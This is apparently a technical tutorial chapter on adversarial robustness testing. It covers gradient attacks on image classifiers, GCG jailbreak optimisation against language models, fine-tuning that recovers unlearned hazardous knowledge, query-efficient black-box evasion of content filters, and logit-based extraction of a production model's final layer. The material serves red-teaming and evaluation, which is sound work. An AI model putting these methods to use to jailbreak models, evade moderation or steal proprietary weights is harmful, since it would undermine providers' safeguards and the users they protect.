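In general, with $n$ inputs and weights of size $m$, the aligned changes move the score by $\epsilon m n$, while random changes typically move it by $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$. Knowing the gradient therefore multiplies the effect by $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 here. But in the two-pixel classifier, a random choice of signs flips the answer one time in four, so a tester hardly needs the gradient. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an intermediate case, a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, for which random noise had to be at least 15 times larger than the adversarial change to have even a 1% chance of causing an error.

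### What carries over to deep networks

The gap between random and deliberate changes is just as clear in deep networks, which are not linear. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tested ResNet50, a standard network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Their gradient attack found an adversarial change for 94.2% of the images. They then made 2,000 random changes to each of those images, up to ten times as large as the adversarial one, and only 2.5% of the images were ever misclassified. On small pictures of clothing, with 784 inputs instead of 150,528, the same test produced errors for about 57% of the images. That fits the $\sqrt{n}$ rule, though the networks also differed in other ways.

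The exact probabilities don't apply to real classifiers. If the boundary around each photograph were perfectly flat, a random change ten times the size of the smallest adversarial one would cross it only in a 39-standard-deviation event, and Sutton and colleagues should have seen no errors. They did see some, so either real boundaries curve towards some of the images, or the gradient attack sometimes failed to find the smallest change.

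FGSM is exact only for linear models and close relatives such as logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, and the success of their attack supported this. With a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, it fooled one neural network 89.4% of the time. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner also found that the logit of the wrong class rises almost in a straight line along the way to an adversarial example. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) split the path from an image to its adversarial version into stretches on which the network is exactly linear, and found more of these stretches in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The two findings are compatible because a path made of many short straight pieces can still be fairly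 straight overall. Even so, the gradient a tester computes at the starting image may no longer be right at the edge of the budget.

### Projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works as follows.

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
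3. Move every part of the input by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any part has moved further than $\epsilon$ from its original value, bring it back to the limit. This is the projection. Do the same for values that are no longer valid, such as a brightness above 1.
5. Repeat from step 2.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

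An invented model with two pixels shows how this can succeed where FGSM fails. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the pixels, with a budget of 0.1 each, and suppose the wrong class's score minus the right class's score is

$$s = -0.3 + 3a + 0.5b - 20ab$$

The model makes a mistake when $s$ is above zero. At the start, raising either pixel raises $s$, so FGSM raises both by 0.1. That gives $s = -0.15$, and the model is still right. PGD with steps of 0.04 does better:

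| Step | $a$ | $b$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.10 (cut back from 0.12) | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.08 | +0.12 |
| 5 | 0.10 | −0.10 (cut back from −0.12) | +0.15 |

Once $a$ has risen, the last term in the formula makes a higher $b$ worse for the attacker. PGD recomputes the gradient after the first step, so it then starts lowering $b$.

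PGD can still get stuck at a point where every small move lowers the loss, even though a worse failure exists elsewhere. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how often this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but with very similar losses. Some of the changes they found pointed against the gradient at the original image, which a one-step attack could never do. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. They accept that isolated, much worse points might exist, and their evidence comes from two sets of small images.

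### Attacking the gap between logits

The loss that developers use in training isn't always the best one to use in an attack. Suppose the right class's logit is 20 higher than the wrong class's. The wrong class then has a probability of about two in a billion, and the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning rounds the right class's probability to exactly 1. The computed loss is zero, and its gradient may be zero or misleading, which is one form of gradient masking. The gap between the two logits is still 20, and its gradient still shows how to narrow it.

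With three or more classes, maximising the usual loss can also lead an attack to an input that the model still classifies correctly. If the right class has a probability of 0.40 and two others have 0.30 each, the loss is 0.92 and the model is correct. If the right class has 0.45 and one other has 0.55, the loss is only 0.80 but the model is wrong. An attack that maximises the loss would select the first input over the second.

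Carlini and Wagner therefore attacked the gap itself. Their method looks for the smallest change that makes the model choose a particular wrong class $t$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

$Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, and $\|\delta\|_2$ is the ordinary length of the change. The first term keeps the change small. The second is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of $t$, and it stops falling once $t$ is ahead by $\kappa$. A tester who wants a confident mistake chooses a larger $\kappa$. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest $c$ at which the attack succeeds.

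In the two-pixel classifier of cats and dogs, the logit gap is $2x_1 - 3x_2$, which is 0.3 for the original image. The smallest change that reduces it to zero is (−0.046, +0.069), with a length of 0.083. PGD instead tests whether the model fails within a budget fixed in advance. Testers often use the logit gap as the loss inside PGD.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses in 1,000 attacks on handwritten digits. When they aimed for the hardest wrong class, attacks using the logit gap or the ordinary training loss always succeeded, but the average distortion was 6.03 with the logit gap and 7.76 with the training loss. Measuring the gap in probabilities instead of logits reduced the success rate to 18%. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found a similar effect on a small photograph classifier, where replacing the logits with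 probabilities or the training loss reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 88.62%.

The choice of attack can change whether a defence appears to work. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on another network's output probabilities, had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on every image. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after they rounded each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels that an image file can store, because rounding can undo a very small change.

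### Text and bytes

Tokens can't be changed in small steps, but a language model first looks up each token in a table of numbers, and that step can be rewritten so that it has a gradient. As *ADAPT* (2026) explains, looking up row $i$ of the table gives the same result as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, a list with 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a gradient, which contains one number for every token in the vocabulary. The estimated effect of swapping one token for another is the new token's number minus the old one's.

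Swapping one token for another is a large change, so the gradient's estimate of its effect on the loss can be badly wrong. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) use the estimate only to shortlist swaps. In their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the tester chooses an output that the model should not give and the input tokens that the attack may replace, then swaps those tokens to lower the loss on that output.

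1. Compute the gradient for every replaceable position.
2. At each position, list the tokens that the gradient predicts will lower the loss most.
3. Draw a random batch of candidates from these lists, each with a single token swapped.
4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its exact loss.
5. Keep the best candidate and repeat.

Suppose a tester wants a film-review classifier to call a mildly positive review negative, and may replace the word "fine". With invented numbers, the last steps might look like this:

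| Replacement | Change in loss predicted by the gradient | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| passable | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| okay | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| decent | −0.4 | +0.1 |

The gradient ranks "passable" first, but the exact scores favour "okay", so the method keeps "okay".

Twenty replaceable positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allow about 640,000 single swaps, of which GCG typically scores 512 at each step. Small details of the search greatly affect how often it succeeds. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, differs mainly in considering swaps at only one position per step. When Zou and colleagues tried to make the open-weight chat model Vicuna produce exact target strings, GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%.

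The same method works on files, with the 256 possible byte values as the vocabulary. The tester has to restrict replacements to bytes that can change without breaking the file.

Gradients are less useful for text than for images. *GlitchMiner* (2024) considers only nearby tokens because a straight-line estimate is most accurate close to the starting point. Its purpose is harmless, as it finds glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that a model handles erratically. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) uses a text-generating model instead of the gradient to propose token swaps. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) keeps GCG's exact scoring but replaces the true gradient with a prediction that takes less computation.

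GCG is also slow. Nasr and colleagues note that it takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise 20 tokens, and that expert humans routinely do better than automated attacks on language models. But the algorithms are improving. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

### Attacking internal activations

A tester with the weights can also skip the input and change the model's internal values, which researchers call activations. Split the network into an early part $f_1$, which turns the input into activations, and a later part $f_2$, which turns those into an answer. The problem becomes

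$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_2(f_1(x) + \delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

Activations are continuous values even when the input is text, so PGD works on them directly. Casper and colleagues, in their paper on audits, argue that attacking activations is also useful because later layers represent more abstract concepts. A single change there may produce a failure that would take a very unusual input to trigger.

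The budget is harder to choose for activations than for pixels, which all have the same range. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) limits each attacked activation to the range seen on unaltered inputs, so that the attack doesn't produce states the model never enters. Other settings vary widely. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses 8 steps and a radius of 2.0 at four depths in the network. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 steps and a radius of 6.0 on the token embeddings and three later layers. These radii can't be compared directly, because the typical size of an activation differs between models and layers.

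The main weakness of these attacks, as Casper, Schulze and colleagues acknowledge, is that they can create internal states that no real input could produce. A failure in such a state might never happen in use. The researchers use the method to prepare a model for failures that nobody has yet found an input to trigger, and they don't assume that an attacker can edit activations.

### Fine-tuning to reveal suppressed abilities

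A tester with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model to check whether an ability the developer tried to remove is really gone. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues took versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B that had been through "unlearning", training meant to erase hazardous biology knowledge. They tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks through the input and six that altered activations or weights.

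One of the best unlearning methods cut the model's score on a multiple-choice test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The best input attack raised the score only to 28%, so a tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack that altered the model raised the score to 66%. For every unlearning method that left the model useful, fine-tuning on at most 128 examples recovered more than 30 percentage points within 16 steps.

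Fine-tuning can teach a model new knowledge as well as reveal what it already had, and some of the training texts were biology papers. But a single step on 64 examples recovered over 25 points for six of the eight methods, and a model seems unlikely to learn that much biology in one step. When the training is longer, a tester can check for new learning by giving the same training to a similar model that never had the knowledge and comparing the results.

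In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) took two precautions that such a test needs. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of an attack with a model, since one failed run may only mean that the settings were poor. They also counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the model rated most harmful might be one that agrees to everything but is no longer competent enough to help. Under these rules, each of the 21 open-weight models they tested scored above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale of harmful compliance after at least one attack.

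For a product whose weights stay private, fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. Che and colleagues found that the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of five input attacks on 64 of 65 models. It also matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team could not see, on 60 of 65. But fine-tuning can greatly overestimate what prompts can do, as in the test where it reached 66% and the prompts reached 28%. The results also come from models derived from a single model.

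### What a failure says about its cause

In the linear example, the tester can see the whole cause. The model has 10,000 small weights, and an attacker can change the input so that their effects all add up in the same direction. But the tester may not be able to see the cause from the altered input alone. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The change FGSM made was the most damaging one possible, but it didn't look related to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

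In a deep network, the tester can run the original and altered inputs and compare the activations they produce. If restoring one component's original values in the altered run corrects the answer, the error passes through that component, whereas a black-box test can only show that the failure exists. Casper and colleagues, writing on audits, count this kind of tracing among the main benefits of white-box access because it allows a more targeted repair.

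Finding where an error passes through a network doesn't explain why training produced it. Suppose an attack on a product classifier concentrates its changes in one corner of the photographs, where many training images had a watermark. That suggests the model relies on the watermark, and the developer can test this by removing watermarks from ordinary photographs and checking whether the model's answers change. Often, though, the changes look like faint static over the whole image and don't suggest a cause. The developer may then have to change the training and repeat the attack to learn whether the data or the design was responsible.

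The other attacks leave different questions unanswered. If fine-tuning restores an ability, this shows that the earlier training hid it, but not which prompt would bring it out. An activation attack shows that the later layers respond badly to some internal state, but the tester still has to look for an input that produces a similar state. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well their 11 attacks worked across models. They take this as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms, but warn that the similarity may be limited.

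### The tester's choices

Before running an attack, the tester has to settle several things, and a poor choice can make a weak model look strong.

- The loss: the logit gap is a good default for classifiers, because it keeps a useful gradient when the model is very confident. For language models, the loss is usually the improbability of a chosen output, and an easily reached output may not be the harm that the tester cares about.
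- The budget: this comes from the threat model, and the tester should fix it before seeing any results. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 for handwritten digits, which are nearly pure black and white, but 0.007 for photographs, where larger changes become visible. The tester must also choose how to measure size. Limiting each pixel allows faint changes everywhere, while limiting the number of pixels allows a few large ones.
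- The number of steps and their size: together the steps must be able to cross the budget. Ten steps of 0.001 can't reach the edge of a budget of 0.03. Very large steps overshoot. One automatic rule, used in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), starts with steps of $2\epsilon$ and halves them when progress stalls. The tester should keep going until the loss levels off.
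- The number of restarts: if each random start has a 10% chance of finding a failure, one start will usually miss it, five find it 41% of the time and twenty 88%. An input counts as a failure if any start succeeds. The gain may be small in practice. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), going from 5 restarts to 20 lowered robust accuracy by only about 0.2%.
- Targeted or untargeted: an untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer and is cheaper, so it suits a developer who wants to know how often the model can fail at all. A targeted attack aims at one wrong answer, and suits cases where only some mistakes do harm. With 1,000 classes, trying every target means 999 attacks per image, and Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 targets instead. They reported the easiest, average and hardest targets separately, since an attacker who will accept any mistake needs only the easiest.

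## Testing with scores or outputs only

A tester without the weights has to learn about the model one query at a time. This can take many queries, as with the linear model with 10,000 inputs, whose answer changes from "yes" to "no" when its score falls from 0.5 to below zero.

For an input of 10,000 numbers, a tester with white-box access can get the whole gradient from one backward pass, the calculation that produces it. A tester who sees only scores needs 10,001 queries to estimate the gradient by finite differences, one for the original input and one for each number changed in turn.

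With labels only, those small changes would get a "yes" every time, so the tester first has to get near the boundary. To do this, the tester finds an input that gets a "no" and repeatedly halves the line between it and the original input. From there, changing a single value in the input can flip the label, and more halving shows how large that change must be. Values with larger weights need smaller changes. Ten halvings measure the change to about one part in a thousand, or ten bits, so measuring the whole gradient takes about 100,000 queries.

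### Changing every input at once

An attack can succeed with a much rougher gradient. Suppose the tester tosses a coin for each input, moves all 10,000 up or down accordingly, and reads the score. If the score falls, slightly more than half of the moves were in the damaging direction, typically about 5,040. One round of tosses is almost worthless, but the tester can average many rounds, weighting each by how far the score moved:

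$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{S(x+\sigma u_j)-S(x)}{\sigma}\,u_j$$

Here $S$ is the score, $\sigma$ is the size of each move, and $u_j$ is the list of +1s and −1s from round $j$. For this model, the share of correct signs in the estimate after $m$ rounds is about $\Phi(\sqrt{m/10{,}000})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 55% after 160 rounds and 75% after 4,550.

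The smaller the budget, the more signs the attack must get right. Suppose the tester needs to lower the score by 0.5. With a budget of 0.01 per input, a perfect attack lowers it by 1.0, so three quarters of the signs must be right. With 0.05 per input, a perfect attack lowers it by 5.0, so 55% is enough.

The same method works with labels. If the tester starts at the boundary, the label after each round shows whether the score rose or fell. Each label gives only one bit, but averaging these bits takes just $\pi/2$ (about 1.6) times as many rounds as averaging scores.

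| Method | Queries to flip the answer, budget 0.01 | Queries to flip the answer, budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, one backward pass | 1 | 1 |
| Scores, one input at a time | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Scores, random directions | 4,550 | 160 |
| Labels, each input to ten bits | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Labels, random directions from the boundary | 7,150 | 250 |

The figures are approximate, and the label rows exclude the few queries needed to reach the boundary. Random directions save little when the budget is small but a great deal when it is large. In a deep network, the gradient also changes as the attack changes the input, so a real attack has to estimate it repeatedly.

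### Gradient estimates on a real classifier

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimated gradients using pairs of opposite random directions and fed the estimates to PGD. They attacked Inception v3, a photograph classifier whose inputs have 268,203 values, so estimating a single gradient by finite differences would take 268,204 queries. They tried to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong class, with a perturbation budget of 0.05.

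| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Price at $2.40 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for every class | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

The price is roughly what the company Clarifai charged for its nudity detector at the time, after the first 2,500 queries.

The attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed over 200 times as many queries with labels alone as with full scores, compared with 1.6 times in the linear model. Much of that difference comes from their method of making a substitute score from labels. They added random noise to an image many times and counted how often the model still returned the wanted label, so each reading of the score took a batch of queries.

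They also fooled Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for only some classes. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports that making one such image takes about 20,000 queries. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google allowed in 2019, that would take about 11 minutes.

### Random search

A tester can also skip the gradient entirely. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, used a simple loop:

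1. Cover the image with vertical stripes, each raising or lowering the colours by the full budget.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set its colours to the top or bottom of the budget.
3. Query the model. Keep the change if it narrows the gap between the right class's score and the best wrong one, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

With a budget of 0.05 and any wrong answer counted as success, the attack needed an average of 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. The median on VGG-16 was one query, so the stripes alone caused a wrong answer for at least half of the images.

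The square shape matters because these networks first scan the image with small square filters, and a square patch fills more of those filters than scattered pixels do. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of pixels at random positions, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 339. Squares would have no advantage against the linear model if the signs of its weights followed no pattern.

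Averages like these can mislead because they usually cover only the successful attacks. In a test on the Inception v3 image classifier that limited the overall length of the change to each image, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and an older method, SimBA, averaged 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images where these two and a third method all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

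### Walking along the boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first practical attack of this kind to use labels alone. It starts with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it gradually towards the original image. At each step, the attack tries a small random move sideways and then a small move towards the original, and keeps the result only if the model is still wrong. If the model is still wrong after far fewer than half of the sideways moves, the moves are too long and the attack shortens them.

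On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image before its change to the image stopped shrinking. A tester who only wants a change too faint to notice can stop much earlier. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack used about 16,000 forward passes and as many backward passes, but its final changes were no smaller than the Boundary Attack's.

The Boundary Attack discards every failed move, but *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the failures too. It finds a point on the boundary by binary search, tries small random changes around that point, and averages them, counting those that leave the model wrong as positive and the others as negative. This is the one-bit estimate from the linear model. The attack then steps in the estimated direction, returns to the boundary and repeats the process.

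The median lengths of the change on ResNet-50 show the difference:

| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong class | HopSkipJump, any wrong class | HopSkipJump, one chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 10.95 |

Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 9.75 shifts each pixel value by about 6 of the 255 brightness levels, and a change of length 0.84 shifts it by about half a level. After 20,000 queries, an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer still has to make the change much smaller.

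Vassilev and colleagues write that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a fair guide when the attacker wants an ordinary image classifier to give any wrong answer. It is much too low for HopSkipJump when the attacker wants a specific wrong answer, and it was not measured on products that monitor for attacks.

### Some queries cost more than others

A count of queries treats them all alike, but a site that screens uploads for banned images doesn't. A harmless picture simply appears on the site, while an image that the filter flags may get the account suspended. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore write the attacker's cost as

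$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $c_0$ is the small cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. They measured both counts on ResNet-50, treating the class to be evaded as "flagged". To reach a change of 8 brightness levels, HopSkipJump needed a median of 3,591 queries, 1,789 of them flagged. RayS, another label-only attack, needed 328, with 244 flagged. If a site closed an account after five flagged uploads, HopSkipJump would use up 358 accounts per image and RayS 49.

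Attacks that work near the boundary get flagged this often because about half of their queries land on the flagged side. An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by changing the search method. Binary search finds the boundary to one part in a thousand in about ten queries, of which roughly five get flagged. Approaching from the unflagged side in steps of a thousandth takes up to a thousand queries, but only the last gets flagged.

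Using this idea, Debenedetti and colleagues cut RayS's flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, while making 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. The trade was much worse for HopSkipJump, where their version cut flagged queries by a factor of at most 1.8 and multiplied unflagged ones by at least 350. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that such attacks treat unflagged queries as free, and designs attacks for cases where these queries have some cost, but less than flagged ones. Developers can estimate the cost of each kind of query for their own product and report the two counts separately.

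### Scores from a language model

Scores are especially useful for attacking language models, because the model's output may not change until an attack works. Suppose a model labels film reviews and gives one review a 95% probability of being "positive". A tester replaces "fine" with "okay" and the probability falls to 90%. The model still answers "positive", so a tester who sees only the answer would discard a change that helped.

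A tester who can't see the model's probabilities can sometimes score attacks another way. Nasr and colleagues describe attacks on language models as a loop that proposes candidates, scores them and improves the best ones. Their reinforcement-learning attack doesn't require logits because it rewards a candidate according to how the model behaves. But a score based on finished text is often the same for an attempt that nearly worked and one that came nowhere close.

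Many commercial interfaces have offered log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, usually for only the few most likely tokens. Developers use them to judge how confident a model is. Some interfaces also let users set a logit bias, a number that the service adds to a chosen token's logit to make that token more or less likely.

### How logits revealed part of the model

Together, these two features exposed facts that companies were keeping secret. In its last step, a language model uses a fixed table of weights to turn $h$ internal numbers into one logit for each token. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while $h$ is only a few thousand, so the logits can't all vary independently.

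Suppose a toy model has two internal numbers, $a$ and $b$, and three tokens whose logits are always $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. An outsider who collects outputs such as (1, 2, 3), (4, 1, 5) and (2, 0, 2) will find that every further output is a linear combination of the first two, and can conclude that the model has two internal numbers, so $h = 2$.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to OpenAI's models, with the company's permission. The interface returned log-probabilities for only five tokens, so they used the bias to bring other tokens into view. If $R$ is a token that is already near the top and $B$ is a large bias on token $i$, then

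$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

where $z$ is a logit and $y$ a reported log-probability. Each query reveals four logits relative to $R$, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt.

The attack showed that $h$ was 1,024 for OpenAI's small model ada and 2,048 for babbage. It also recovered their entire last layers, up to an unknown linear transformation, for $4 and $12. It found the exact $h$ of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo for $200 and $800, but OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the number. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's $h$ at about 4,096. This is partly a guess, because their raw estimate was between 4,600 and 4,650, and they chose the nearest power of two below that and attributed the excess to faulty outputs.

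Knowing one layer isn't enough to compute gradients, and Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences. But the discovery does let score-based attacks use fewer queries. Once an outsider knows how the logits depend on each other, they can calculate the full set from a few thousand of them. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that getting a full set then takes about 800 queries instead of 20,000 or more. This pattern of dependence can also be used to identify the model behind a product, although even slight fine-tuning can change it.

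Logits can also reveal information about the input. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three open models pictures of simple objects and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a blue sphere. The logits for "yes" and "no" mainly revealed whether the picture was noisy. From a longer list of top logits, a simple classifier could also identify the sphere's size and material, which the question didn't mention.

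### Restrictions since 2024

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini, Paleka and colleagues warned them. The researchers had suggested several defences, including adding noise to the logits and refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities. Hiding log-probabilities alone doesn't stop the attack, because an outsider can raise a token's bias until that token becomes the top choice, then work out its logit from the bias needed. The best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available.

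Finlayson and colleagues concede that removing the logit bias feature would work, but note that customers use it to block unwanted words. They would prefer that companies keep the feature, because outsiders can also use the signature to check whether a provider has changed its model without announcing it.

By 2026, access to scores varied by model and by setting. Fedzechkina and colleagues say that many interfaces to leading models expose the top 20 logits. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user posted a working request for the top 20 log-probabilities from GPT-4.1 nano, a model that doesn't reason before answering. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another user wrote that OpenAI's reasoning models had never offered log-probabilities.

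The same model can give logit access under one setting and output-only access under another. In January 2026, a user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but returned an empty list if the request also required a fixed output format. The thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, active in March, quotes an error message refusing log-probabilities for reasoning models. Testers should send a real request with the product's own settings before recording the access level, and repeat it when the provider updates the model.

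### Fine-tuning services that report a loss

Some providers let customers upload examples and fine-tune a private copy of a model. Customers never see the weights, but the service may report the training loss so they can follow progress. This loss is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the answers in the examples, and customers choose both the questions and the answers.

If the customer can make the training steps very small, the copy hardly changes, and the reported loss is almost the same as the original model's. The customer could then compare candidate inputs by their loss, even if the ordinary interface returns only text. In the film-review example, they would upload both versions of the review with the answer "negative" and see which had the lower loss.

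A fine-tuning service that reports loss gives an outsider grey-box access. The outsider can alter a copy of the model and measure the result, which plain queries don't allow, but can't compute a gradient. The service reveals less if it rounds the loss or averages it over many examples. If each upload starts a slow, paid job, every measurement takes time and money. A developer who offers both fine-tuning and plain queries should test the two services together, since removing scores from one achieves little if the other still reports them.

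### When a developer should use these tests

A developer with the weights can usually find failures faster with gradients, but black-box tests are useful for estimating how difficult an attack would be for an outsider. A single success rate summarizes this poorly because it depends on when the tester stopped. A more useful report gives the success rate at several query counts, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000, with the number of flagged queries and the price at each. A limit of 100 queries, which some practitioners set, would stop a typical label-only RayS attack but not a typical score-based Square Attack on the same kind of classifier. The limit may therefore protect very little if the product returns scores.

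Attacks that use only scores or outputs can test parts of a system that have no gradient, such as decision trees, hand-written rules or software that converts file formats. The Boundary Attack needs to know only whether each attempt succeeded. For a speech recogniser, success could mean that more than half of the words come out wrong.

A black-box test can cover the whole product. A photo site might shrink each upload, compress it and run a filter before calling the classifier, and the shrinking and compression may defeat an attack computed on the classifier alone. Brendel and colleagues attacked Clarifai's brand and celebrity recognisers using only the top name returned. Some of the changes they made to images were as faint as those used against research models, but most were much larger and a few were slightly visible.

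The tester should leave rate limits and account bans on, or at least record when they would have taken effect. The tester should also spread queries over many accounts to test the per-account limits. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues point out that stopping people who do this requires pooling all users' query records, which creates a privacy risk.

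## Testing with attacks made on public models

Rate limits, account bans and hidden scores do little against an attacker who hardly queries the product at all. A transfer attack has three steps:

1. Download a surrogate, or train one on similar data.
2. Compute an adversarial example on the surrogate with a white-box method such as PGD.
3. Submit the finished example to the product.

This works only if an attack computed on the downloaded model also fools the product's model. How often that happens depends mainly on how closely the two models are related.

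### Why attacks carry over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived an estimate of how much damage survives the move. Let $g$ be the gradient of the product's loss, $\hat g$ the gradient of the surrogate's loss, and $\theta$ the angle between them. If the attacker moves the input a short distance $\epsilon$ along $\hat g$, the product's loss rises by about

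$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta$$

An attacker with the product's own gradient would get $\epsilon\|g\|$, so $\cos\theta$ is the share of the white-box damage that a transfer attack keeps.

In this example, the product is the cat-and-dog classifier, whose logit gap is $2x_1 - 3x_2$, or 0.3 for the image (0.6, 0.3). The attacker has one of two made-up surrogate models and changes the image by a total length of 0.1.

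| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | $3x_1 - 2x_2 - 1$ | $4x_1 - x_2 - 1.8$ |
| Surrogate's gap before and after | 0.20, then −0.16 | 0.30, then −0.11 |
| $\cos\theta$ with the product | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Product's gap afterwards | −0.03 (dog) | +0.03 (cat) |

Each attack changes its own surrogate's answer, but only the attack from A also changes the product's answer. The attack from B would need a length of about 0.113 to do so.

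With a larger budget, an attack can succeed using a poorer surrogate. In the linear model with 10,000 inputs, a surrogate that matches the signs of only 55% of the target's weights is good enough at a budget of 0.05 per input, and the attack takes one query instead of about 160.

The formula also helps with an old dispute about why attacks transfer. Researchers first attributed transfer to similar decision boundaries across models, and supported this by showing that aligning two models' boundaries increased transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reviews the objections, one of which is that attacks often transfer better from one model to another than in the opposite direction, whereas similarity should be the same both ways. In the formula, $\cos\theta$ is the same both ways, but $\|g\|$ depends only on the target, so a model with steep gradients is easier to attack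 from any surrogate.

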